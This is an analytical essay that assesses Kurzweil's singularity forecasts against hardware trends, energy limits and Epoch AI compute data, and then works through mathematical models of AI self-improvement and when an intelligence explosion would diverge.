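| Kurzweil (2005): effective models of all brain regions by the mid-2020s | Missed; the fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, was first mapped in full in 2024 |
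| Kurzweil (2005): Turing test by the end of 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil (2005): singularity in 2045 | Open |

Hardware forecasts have been much more accurate than forecasts of intelligence. Grace (2015) compared prices at the time with an extrapolation of Moravec's price graph and found that a billion operations per second cost about $3, compared with the $1 the graph implied. That error is small for a trend that spans many orders of magnitude.

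How badly Kurzweil missed his price forecast depends on what counts as a calculation. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, launched in 2025 at $1,999, does about 10¹⁴ standard 32-bit operations per second, or 5 × 10¹³ per $1,000, which is 1/200 of what he forecast. But in 2001 Kurzweil had assumed that computers would come to use simpler, brain-like calculations, at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. Nvidia advertises about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for the least precise arithmetic that AI software can use. At that rate, the card provides about a sixth of the forecast number per $1,000.

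His formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁰ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2005. By the standard count, the computing power that $1,000 buys then grew about a thousandfold in twenty years, doubling about every two years. At that rate, $1,000 would not buy 10²⁶ calculations per second until about 2100, even starting from Nvidia's higher figure. The calculation behind the 2045 date therefore no longer works, unless computing prices start to fall much faster, for example because of AI-designed hardware.

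The Turing test forecast has held up better. Kurzweil's date of 2029 looked extravagant to many critics in 2005, but it no longer does. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, reported that people who chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took the program for the human 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil's public bet on 2029 has stricter rules, under which the judges interview each candidate for two hours. By late 2026, AI systems matched experts at many kinds of written work, but people still disagreed about whether any was as good as humans at most intellectual tasks.

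Kurzweil's forecasts outside computing did worse. He expected biotechnology to overcome most major diseases in the 2010s, but it did not. He also expected that in the 2020s cheap tabletop machines would assemble almost any product out of molecules, and there is no sign of them. These failures count more against the law of accelerating returns, which is supposed to cover all technology, than against the narrower trend in computing.

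### Hardware came first

If hardware alone were sufficient for intelligence, human-level AI should have appeared when machines reached the estimates of the brain's computing power. Several supercomputers passed Moravec's 1988 figure by the early 2000s. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured over 10 trillion operations per second. By 2005 the fastest machines had reached 10¹⁴, Moravec's later estimate and the bottom of Kurzweil's range, but none of these computers could hold a conversation or understand a story.

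Neither Kurzweil nor Moravec had claimed that powerful hardware alone would produce human-level AI. Kurzweil called hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient", and Moravec complained that AI researchers had no access to supercomputers. Moravec's field, robotics, gives some evidence that hardware mattered. AI researchers' machines stayed at about a million instructions per second for decades, and when they reached a hundred million in the 1990s, robots began to drive long distances.

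Kurzweil expected the missing software to come mainly from brain scanning, because scanner resolution was doubling every year. AI Impacts points out that he never showed that scientists would understand the brain by the time the hardware was ready. They did not, and the systems of the 2020s came mostly from training large artificial neural networks on huge amounts of text. Even if he is right that human-level AI will arrive by 2029, he will have been largely wrong about the method. He had mentioned the possibility of learning from text in 2001, when he wrote that computers would learn to read and could then work through all the world's literature, but he thought copying the brain was the more compelling route.

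Once developers had a method that could use more computing, hardware became a much better guide to what AI could do. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues measured how well language models predict the next piece of a text. Their measure was the loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the piece that actually comes next. As long as model size and data also grew, the loss fell along a smooth curve as compute increased:

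Loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Because the exponent is small, large increases in compute bring modest reductions in loss. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a fall of 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times the compute. The table starts from a model with a loss of 3. The third column gives the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the correct next piece.

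| Compute | Loss | Probability of the correct next piece | Time needed if compute doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 5% | – |
| 10 times | 2.67 | 7% | 7 years |
| 1,000 times | 2.12 | 12% | 20 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 1.50 | 22% | 40 years |

At the pace of Moore's law, reaching the last row would take two generations of engineers. Developers moved much faster by spending more on each model and improving their methods. The formula cannot hold forever, because no reader can predict a text perfectly. Later versions include a minimum loss that no amount of compute can remove.

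A scaling law is better evidence than a comparison with the brain, because researchers can test it on one model before they build the next. But it predicts loss, a measure of a model's error in predicting text, and nobody has found the loss at which a system becomes as capable as a person. A small drop in loss can turn a program that usually fails at a task into one that usually succeeds, or it can make no visible difference. Forecasters can therefore use compute to estimate fairly well how accurately the next model will predict text, but much less well when AI will be able to do a given job.

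### The quarrel over the charts

Kurzweil's critics also attacked the curves themselves. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis argues that natural growth never stays exponential. In Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the model is the logistic curve, where growth depends both on how much has already happened and on how much room is left:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Early on, the curve is almost identical to an exponential. The two do not differ by 15 per cent until growth has reached 13 per cent of the ceiling, so growth that looks perfectly exponential to a forecaster may have only a sevenfold increase left. Total US oil production looked exponential from 1859 to 1951, then fell below the exponential trend.

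Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off but says the next one takes over, as has happened at least four times in computing. Modis answers that a series of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Kurzweil agrees there must be a final limit and thinks it is more than a century away.

Modis is right about the shape of the curve, but his estimates of the ceilings were too low. In 2012, when Intel's largest chips had about 3 billion transistors, he expected less than an eightfold increase before growth ended. Apple's M3 Max processor had 92 billion in 2023. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 per cent of the population within ten years, though he allowed for growth later. By 2024 well over half of those people were online. Early growth is not enough to rule out a ceiling or to locate one.

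The charts of historical milestones are much weaker evidence than the chart of computing prices. *The Singularity Is Near* plots events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web and finds that the gaps between them shrink steadily. The biologist P. Z. Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked the events to fit the line. Kurzweil argues that fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, show the same acceleration. This answers the charge that he alone chose the events, but the lists could all share a bias, since people remember recent events in more detail. Modis, who had condensed these lists into 28 milestones, noted that continuing the exponential pattern would require more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century, and nothing close to that happened.

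Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, found a further problem with the chart, which has logarithmic scales on both axes. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, he argues that any such chart puts the singularity at "now", whenever someone draws it. Benjamin Franklin could have drawn one in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening that year. The chart measures time backwards from the present, so the gaps between events shrink toward zero as they approach it. For example, events 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago are 900 and 90 years apart, and the last is 10 years from the present.

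Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, answered that a line on a chart with a logarithmic time axis cannot validly be extended, and that he had used these charts only to show past acceleration. That is a fair reply, but it means that any date for the singularity must come from the trend in computing and Kurzweil's assumptions about brains and software, not from the milestones.

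Kurzweil also wrote that technology was approaching the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes explosive. The blog post *singularity is near* (2005) points out that an exponential has no knee. On a ten-year chart, the curve of something that doubles every year stays in the bottom tenth until nearly year 7 and then seems to shoot up. On a twenty-year chart, it seems to shoot up after year 16. Kurzweil conceded to Kelly that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" but argued that its effects do not. When the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared, but the same eightfold growth from 10 million transformed daily life. On this reading, the knee depends on how much computing it takes to change society, which can't be read off the curve.

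The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter also objected to the idea of a knee in the curve, and for years he thought human-level AI was very far off. In a 2023 interview he said that recent progress in AI had overturned some of his core beliefs and that he found its speed terrifying. He changed his mind because of what the new systems could do, which doesn't affect the mathematical objection to the knee.

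## Can computing power keep growing, and does the premise need it to?

Shrinking transistors once made chips faster, cheaper and more efficient at the same time. Each new generation since the mid-2000s has brought smaller gains. Yet the compute used to train the largest AI models has grown faster than transistor counts ever did under Moore's law, because developers buy more chips and run them for longer. Money, electricity and physics limit how long this can continue. Some versions of the singularity would fail if it stopped, but not those in which a machine improves its own software, since it could get better on the chips it already had.

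### Why clocks stopped speeding up

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage by the same factor. The power it uses is roughly

Power = capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

Capacitance is the amount of charge the transistor holds per volt, and clock frequency is how often it can switch each second. Suppose that all dimensions and the voltage fall to 0.7 of their old values. Capacitance also falls to 0.7, and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. The power per transistor is then 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. Each transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip, and the chip does 2.8 times as much work for the same power. (Kurzweil had assumed a fourfold gain.)

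This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, broke down around 2005 because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor that switches on at a lower voltage also leaks more current when it is off. At room temperature, lowering that voltage by 60 millivolts can multiply the leakage by as much as ten. If the voltage stays the same while everything else shrinks, each transistor uses as much power as before (0.7 × 1 × 1.4 is about 1), so a chip with twice as many transistors uses twice the power and overheats. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, and the company cancelled its planned successor. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors reached only a little over 6 gigahertz, in short bursts. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 AI chip now used as the standard unit for counting AI compute, runs at 1.83 gigahertz.

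Gains in energy efficiency slowed too. Operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years after that, according to measurements cited in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). CMOS is the standard technology for making chips. Each generation of chips also became more expensive to produce. It needs more researchers than the last, and factories whose price doubles about every four years, by a rule of thumb named after the investor Arthur Rock. A leading-edge factory now costs around $20 billion.

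### Better chips without faster clocks

Chip designers turned to parallel work. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. Most of these calculations do not depend on each other, so thousands of arithmetic units can do them at the same time. Graphics processors and Google's TPUs also save transistors by sharing control circuits among many arithmetic units. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 still uses about ten times as many transistors for each 16-bit multiplication as the multiplier itself needs. Further specialisation would remove some of this waste, but the chip would be good at fewer kinds of work.

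A chip can also do many more operations if it uses less precise numbers. A multiplier for 16-bit numbers takes about 4,800 transistors, while one for 4-bit numbers takes about 300. Designers can make this saving only once, because there is little precision left to give up below 4 bits.

Epoch AI compared Nvidia's GB300, a 2025 chip, with its P100 from 2016. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation but has roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it 37 times as cost-effective. Performance here means the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each, so less precise arithmetic doesn't raise it by itself. The P100 had 15 billion transistors and the GB300 has 208 billion, spread over two pieces of silicon. Moore's law in its strict sense, the growth in transistor count, explains a factor of about 14 in the performance gain, and getting more work out of each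 transistor explains the remaining factor of about 14.

Across all the AI chips sold since 2023, performance per dollar has risen by about 49 per cent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. It hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to a new generation, so the trend is rather uncertain (Epoch gives a range of 36 to 66 per cent). Still, there is no sign in these figures that AI computing has stopped getting cheaper.

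### How much is Moore's law and how much is money?

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, about ten-thousandfold in total. GPT-3 took two weeks to train in 2020 and would take under two hours on Colossus, a later cluster in Memphis.

Epoch AI has also divided the growth since 2018 into three factors. Because the factors multiply, the table gives each one's share of the total growth on a logarithmic scale.

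| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 27% |
| More chips per run | 1.69 times | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 times | 33% |

The three factors multiply to 3.6, a little below the 4.2-fold yearly growth that Epoch measured directly, because Epoch's records are incomplete for some models. Chip speed grew 1.41-fold a year, doubling every two years, which is the pace of Moore's law. It was the smallest of the three factors, and developers had to pay for the other two.

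Prices lead to much the same answer. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year while compute has risen fivefold, so each dollar buys 5 ÷ 3.5, or 1.43, times as much as the year before. Over the ten-thousandfold increase, extra spending contributed a factor of about 1,300 and cheaper computing a factor of about 8. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 78 per cent of the increase. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that costs had risen more slowly, 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They charged each run only for the part of the hardware's useful life that it used. With compute growing 4.2-fold a year, their figure puts spending's share at about 60 per cent.

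If budgets stopped rising and chips kept improving at 49 per cent a year, the fivefold increase in computing power that now takes one year would take four. Budgets cannot rise at the present rate for very long. If the largest training run cost $1 billion today, at that rate the largest would cost $150 billion in four years and $276 trillion in ten, more than twice the world's annual output.

Longer training runs will probably stop contributing to compute growth sooner. A developer who waits a few months can start with better chips and algorithms, so a run that takes too long is overtaken by one that began later. Epoch AI puts the longest sensible run at about nine months and expects developers to reach that length around 2027, give or take two years. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 2.7-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold, unless developers added chips faster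 to compensate.

### Power, memory and capital in 2026

At the start of 2026, the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the figure in the tens of gigawatts. One site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and cost $35 billion.

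A data centre of that size takes about two years to build, so many of the sites that will matter in 2028 are already under construction. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site in late 2026, Colossus 2, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. At that rate, the record would double in about a year. The known plans therefore imply slower growth, though developers may still announce other sites or build faster.

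Memory is scarce too. AI chips store the numbers they work on in stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to the processor. An H100 has 80 gigabytes and the newer GB300 has 288, so demand for memory rises faster than the number of chips. Three companies make nearly all of this memory, and the largest, SK Hynix, said in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire output for 2026.

Epoch's sales table implies that buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, sixteen times as much as in the first quarter of 2023. As of June 2026, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep expanding. Some customers are still increasing their spending rapidly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that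 Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in that quarter and that its spending is growing fourfold a year.

The strain on supply has pushed up prices. The cost of renting a given amount of compute used to fall by around 30 per cent a year, but Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it rose 30 per cent in four months of 2026. Growth in the amount of compute sold each quarter has slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, their share of new supply will double each year. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, which leaves room for about two such doublings.

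Epoch nevertheless expects the growth in training compute to continue through 2030. That seems possible only if supply speeds up or developers move compute to training from other uses. But supply is a long way from a plateau. It is more than doubling every year, and the shortages of 2026 come about because demand has outpaced it.

### How far physics allows

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

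E = k_B × T × ln 2

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Today's transistors use about 10⁻¹⁷ joules to switch, according to *Quantum technologies need a Quantum Energy Initiative* (2021). That is several thousand times the minimum.

Conventional chips will probably stop improving well before they reach Landauer's bound. Ho and colleagues estimated where, by adding up the two main energy costs of an operation:

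Energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

The first part is the energy used to switch transistors. A reliable switch needs perhaps 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum, or heat would flip it at random, and even a simple 4-bit multiplication switches about 30 transistors. The second part is the energy used to charge the wires between them. Voltage matters most here, because halving it cuts the energy by three-quarters. Chips run at about 0.7 volts today, and below roughly 0.2 volts leakage cancels the savings. Leakage also ended Dennard scaling, and it limits efficiency as well as speed.

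Nobody knows the best achievable value of each quantity, so the researchers gave each a range and drew thousands of random combinations. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a typical error of a factor of five either way. They calculated that this is about 207 times as efficient as the H100, assuming a 4-bit operation needs a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one.

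| | Joules | Multiple of Landauer's bound |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at 300 kelvin (Landauer's bound) | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 |
| Switching one transistor today | about 10⁻¹⁷ | about 3,500 |
| One 4-bit operation at the estimated limit for conventional chips | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 74,000 |
| One 4-bit operation on Nvidia's GB300 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 32 million |
| One 16-bit operation on Nvidia's H100 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 250 million |

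Nvidia advertises that the GB300 performs 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second at 1,400 watts, which would make it about 440 times less efficient than the estimated limit. Ho and colleagues estimated a smaller gap because they assumed 4-bit arithmetic would save more energy than it did. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, either gap would close in the 2040s.

Cheaper manufacturing could not remove this limit. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and running it for five years used about $3,000 of electricity. If chips of the same efficiency became free, the total cost would fall only elevenfold.

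The limit invalidates the calculation behind Kurzweil's date of 2045, in which $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second. At the estimated maximum energy efficiency of conventional chips, a computer that fast would draw 21 gigawatts, roughly the output of twenty nuclear reactors. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $2 million an hour.

There may be a way past the ceiling, because Landauer's bound applies only to operations that destroy information. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes logically reversible computing, in which a program could always reconstruct its inputs from its outputs. This kind of computing has no known fundamental minimum energy use, but engineers would have to redesign both circuits and software, and slow the circuits down to save energy. Ho and colleagues left such machines out of their estimate, along with optical and analogue computers,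 so their ceiling applies only to the technology the industry uses now.

### Does an explosion need more hardware?

Kurzweil sees growth in computing as the main driver of the singularity. Some of the first mathematical models of an intelligence explosion also relied on it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Moravec and the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff both modelled AI workers that speed up Moore's law and so get faster chips to run on.

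Many recent models leave hardware growth out. They treat the research labour that AI supplies as a product:

AI labour = compute × efficiency

If AI systems double the efficiency of their own software, twice as many of them can run on the same chips and look for the next doubling, so the process can continue without more compute. Ord points out that this is an explosion in the quantity of labour, since the systems need not become any cleverer. He considers it something of a lower bound, because they could also work on becoming more intelligent. Neither Good's argument nor Chalmers's three premises require better chips, although Chalmers relied on them to estimate the timing.

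Hardware could still determine how sudden an intelligence explosion would be. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined the old argument that cheap, powerful processors would lead to human-level software within about two decades. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), a summary of their talk, says critics usually attack that step. Hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970, but machine intelligence had improved far less. Sandberg suspected that the bottleneck was a series of rare insights and slow experiments, which extra staff could not speed up much, so ten thousand people working for one year would probably achieve less than a thousand working for ten.

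If he was right, hardware might be plentiful by the time the software was ready. Suppose an affordable computer becomes powerful enough to run a human-level AI twenty years before programmers finish writing one. If computing prices halve every two years, the same money will by then buy 1,024 such computers. The first human-level AI could immediately run as a thousand copies, or much faster than a person thinks. Researchers call this surplus a hardware overhang. Salamon (2011) gave it as one of four reasons to expect rapid progress after the first human-level AI.

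Shulman and Sandberg concluded that an early singularity would be gradual and a late one sudden. If the software came early, the first human-level AI would need nearly all the hardware its builders could afford, and the supply of new chips would at first limit the speed of an intelligence explosion. If the software came late, there would be a large overhang of spare hardware. They thought it was hard to argue coherently for a singularity that was both late and gradual.

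The systems of the 2020s weaken the first half of this conclusion, because running one copy of a large model takes far less compute than training it. Todd estimates that a single H100, which rents for about $2 an hour, can do the work of about ten people with GPT-5's abilities, and that all the compute in the world could match about 100 million such workers. These numbers are rough, and GPT-5 cannot replace a human researcher. Still, a company with enough chips to train the first human-level AI would probably have enough to run a great many copies immediately, so an early singularity would have an overhang too.

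### What a plateau would stop

A hardware plateau could mean that chips stop getting more efficient, or that the world's total compute stops growing. The two kinds of plateau would have different effects on the three loops that Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*.

| Loop | What one round needs | If chips stop getting more efficient | If total compute stops growing |
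|---|---|---|---|
| Software | A newly trained model | Continues | Continues on existing chips |
| Chip design | New chips from existing factories | Stops | Adds nothing |
| Chip production | New factories and power supplies | Continues, but needs more power for every extra chip | Stops |

The chip design loop can still improve chips a great deal before it reaches the physical limit. With chips 207 times as efficient as the H100, the electricity that powers Todd's 100 million workers could power about 20 billion, more than twice the number of people alive. Better designs could therefore have a huge effect even though they cannot improve forever. The production loop does not depend on better chips, but each round takes much longer.

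If total compute stopped growing, AI progress would lose one of its two main sources. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that more compute and better software have contributed equally to recent progress. Epoch's estimates give a similar split. Each year, better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold (the range is two to six), while training compute has grown fivefold. Together, these have had the same effect as a fifteenfold yearly increase in compute. Better algorithms alone would take about two and a half years to produce that gain, assuming they kept improving as fast without ever more compute for experiments. Researchers dispute that assumption.

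A plateau would therefore rule out Kurzweil's route to the singularity and slow the progress predicted by any forecast that relies on ever larger training runs. Good's loop would still be possible, provided that software improvements could sustain it. A plateau would also limit the overhang, which builds up only while hardware gets cheaper before the software exists. Shulman and Sandberg's late, sudden singularity would become less sudden, because the first human-level AI would have less spare compute to use. Sandberg listed deliberately slowing Moore's law among the possible precautions, but questioned who would want to do it.

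## When does self-improvement run away mathematically?

A self-improvement loop speeds up if research capacity grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. Many recent models of the loop start from one equation:

dA/dt = k × A^p

A stands for capability and dA/dt for the rate at which it improves. The constant k sets the initial pace. The growth exponent, p, determines how much faster progress becomes when capability doubles. With p = 1, doubling capability doubles the rate of improvement. With p = 1.3, the rate rises about 2.5-fold, and with p = 0.7, only 1.6-fold.

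If capability starts at 1, the solution is

A(t) = (1 − (p − 1) × k × t)^(−1/(p − 1))

except when p is exactly 1, where growth is exponential and A(t) = e^(kt). For p above 1, the expression in the outer brackets shrinks to zero at t = 1/((p − 1) × k), and capability goes to infinity. This is a mathematical singularity. The table uses k = 0.7 a year.

| Year | p = 0.7 | p = 1 | p = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
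| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 8.2 | 27 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 16 | 450 |
| 4.7 | 9.9 | 27 | 1.9 million |
| 4.76 | 10 | 28 | infinite |

The curves diverge because each doubling takes 19 per cent less time than the one before when p = 1.3, and 23 per cent more when p = 0.7.

The threshold at p = 1 is sharp, but the date of the mathematical singularity depends on how far p is above 1. With p = 1.001 and the same k, the singularity is more than 1,400 years away. With p = 2, the exponent in Bostrom's model of falling recalcitrance, it is less than 18 months away.

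### Where the exponent comes from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how researchers produce new ideas, and several recent papers apply it to AI. Ord writes it as

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is now the state of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The return to parallel research, λ, is usually at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find, an effect Thorstad compared to fishing in a pond. If the number of researchers stays the same, the growth exponent is 1 − β, which is below 1, so progress is slower than exponential. Jones explained exponential progress by exponential population growth, which supplies more and more researchers.

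With AI, better software supplies the extra labour. If AI does all the research and A measures the efficiency of its software, substituting L = C × A (compute times efficiency) into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If compute stays constant, this is the first equation again, with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β.

For example, suppose λ is 1 and each 10 per cent improvement takes twice as much work as the last. Then β is about 7.3 and p is about −5.3, so progress soon becomes very slow. If each improvement takes only 5 per cent more work than the last, β is about 0.5 and p is about 1.5, and capability in the model reaches infinity in finite time.

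The letter r has two meanings in this literature. Ord uses it for the growth exponent, 1 + λ − β. Others use it for the returns ratio, λ/β, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but their values can differ a lot. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the growth exponent is 1.3 and the returns ratio is 2. Researchers have to estimate λ and β from past software progress, and the true values are still very uncertain.

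### Faster than exponential but never infinite

Raising A to a power is convenient, but real progress need not follow that form. Ord considers the general case, in which the rate of improvement is some function f(A). A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), so the total time to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A)

where the integral runs from the starting level to infinity. If it has a finite value, there is a mathematical singularity at that time.

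In the power-law model, growth that is faster than exponential always ends in a mathematical singularity. Other functions can produce double exponential growth, as in Kurzweil's model, which is also faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity. One such function is dA/dt = k × A × log A, for which the integral is infinite. With k = 0.7, the logarithm of capability doubles about once a year, so a capability of 10 becomes 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. After ten years it has over a thousand digits but is still finite.

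Ord suggests how growth could be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. If there are A AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to log A because they learn a little from each other, then A grows at a rate proportional to A log A. Kurzweil preferred the same equation in 2003 because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But few functions lie between exponential growth and a mathematical singularity, and raising log A to any power above 1 makes the time to infinity finite. Ord admits that if improvement were continuous, this kind of growth would be little more than an interesting footnote.

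### The length of a round

In practice, improvement comes in steps. Developers must train a model, test it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord compares this to the howl from a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which is short enough to ignore. In AI development, a step can take months or years, and Ord calls this time the generation time.

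If every round of self-improvement takes the same time, there can be no mathematical singularity, however large the gains, because only a finite number of rounds have taken place by any given date and each has added a finite amount. For example, if each round takes one year and adds A² to capability A, then capability starting at 1 rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3.3 million. The continuous version of this rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one year, when the stepwise version has only reached 2.

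Ord proves that such a loop reaches a mathematical singularity only if infinitely many rounds of improvement fit into a finite time and capability grows without limit over those rounds. If the rounds shorten too slowly, their total time is infinite, and no singularity occurs however large the gain in each round.

In his first example, the nth round of a loop takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, and there is no mathematical singularity. In his second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, and there is one. Yet the first loop grows far faster on any timescale people care about. If A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four rounds, which take about two years. In the same time the second loop only triples A, and it needs about a century to reach infinity. Whether a model has a mathematical singularity is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous the growth would be.

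According to Ord, Ray Solomonoff described in 1985 the loop behind Chalmers's speed explosion. Computing speed doubles after 2 years, then after 1 more year, then after 6 months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 4 years. Moravec later found that the speed does not have to double each time. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, and the first round takes two years, infinitely many rounds fit into about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time is infinite.

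Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero, because each kind of improvement probably needs some minimum amount of time. The table shows what happens to Solomonoff's loop if no round can take less than three months.

| Year | Speed doubles every 2 years | Solomonoff's loop | Solomonoff's loop with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
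| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | 5.7 | – | 512 |
| 10 | 32 | – | 540 million |

Once the rounds reach their minimum length, the machines' speed grows exponentially, 16-fold a year. If that minimum were one year, the machines would be only 512 times as fast after ten years.

Growth settles into an exponential in this example because every round brings the same doubling. If the gains per round keep increasing, growth can stay faster than exponential even with a floor. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) added a fixed delay to Jones's equation for the time between making an improvement and using it. They proved that any delay, however short, prevents capability from reaching infinity. But if the returns ratio is above 1, the logarithm of capability eventually grows exponentially. With a delay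 of three months and a returns ratio of 1.386, the logarithm doubles about every six months. Capability would go from a thousand times its original level to a million times in about six months, then to a trillion times in another six. The proof assumes that no improvement takes effect immediately.

Real AI development contains many loops of different lengths. In Ord's examples, developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, finding a better training method takes months, and redesigning the software a model uses to carry out tasks takes seconds. He expects the fastest loops to run out of gains quickly unless the model itself also improves, because they affect only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher. He suggests it might be good policy to require leading AI companies to report their generation times. Reporting doubling times would not be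 enough, because a doubling time can fall towards zero while the generation time stays the same, as in the loop that adds A² every year.

### How an explosion would end

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly go through several phases. At first, human researchers drive exponential growth at their own pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds become shorter and growth is faster than exponential. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, capability nears a ceiling and levels off. With the three-month floor, Solomonoff's loop switches to machine-speed exponential growth after 3.75 years.

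The ceiling could be well below the highest possible intelligence. Progress might stop at the best that silicon chips or neural networks can achieve, or sooner if the training data contain too little about some skills. Ord adds that self-improvement could be dangerous even if the shape of the growth curve didn't change. If AI only made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

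Developers could also slow the loop by assigning some of their AI researchers to other work, such as safety. Li and colleagues calculated the effect using illustrative values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. (A λ above 1 means researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way.) Diverting a fixed share only delays the mathematical singularity, and diverting half makes the wait 2.6 times as long. To slow growth to an ordinary exponential, the diverted share would have to keep rising, reaching 47 per cent when capability was ten times its starting level and 85 per cent when it was a thousand times.

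### What a mathematical singularity can measure

Whether growth looks explosive also depends on what A measures, as the chess ratings showed. Ord points out that a mathematical singularity remains on a logarithmic scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm. But the singularity can disappear if the new measure has an upper limit.

Imagine a system whose success rate at some task rises by ten percentage points a year.

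| Year | Success rate | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | 60% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 70% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 80% | 5 |
| 4 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 100% | infinite |

The number of tasks per failure follows the curve for p = 2 and has a mathematical singularity in year 5, but only because the system stops making mistakes at this task that year.

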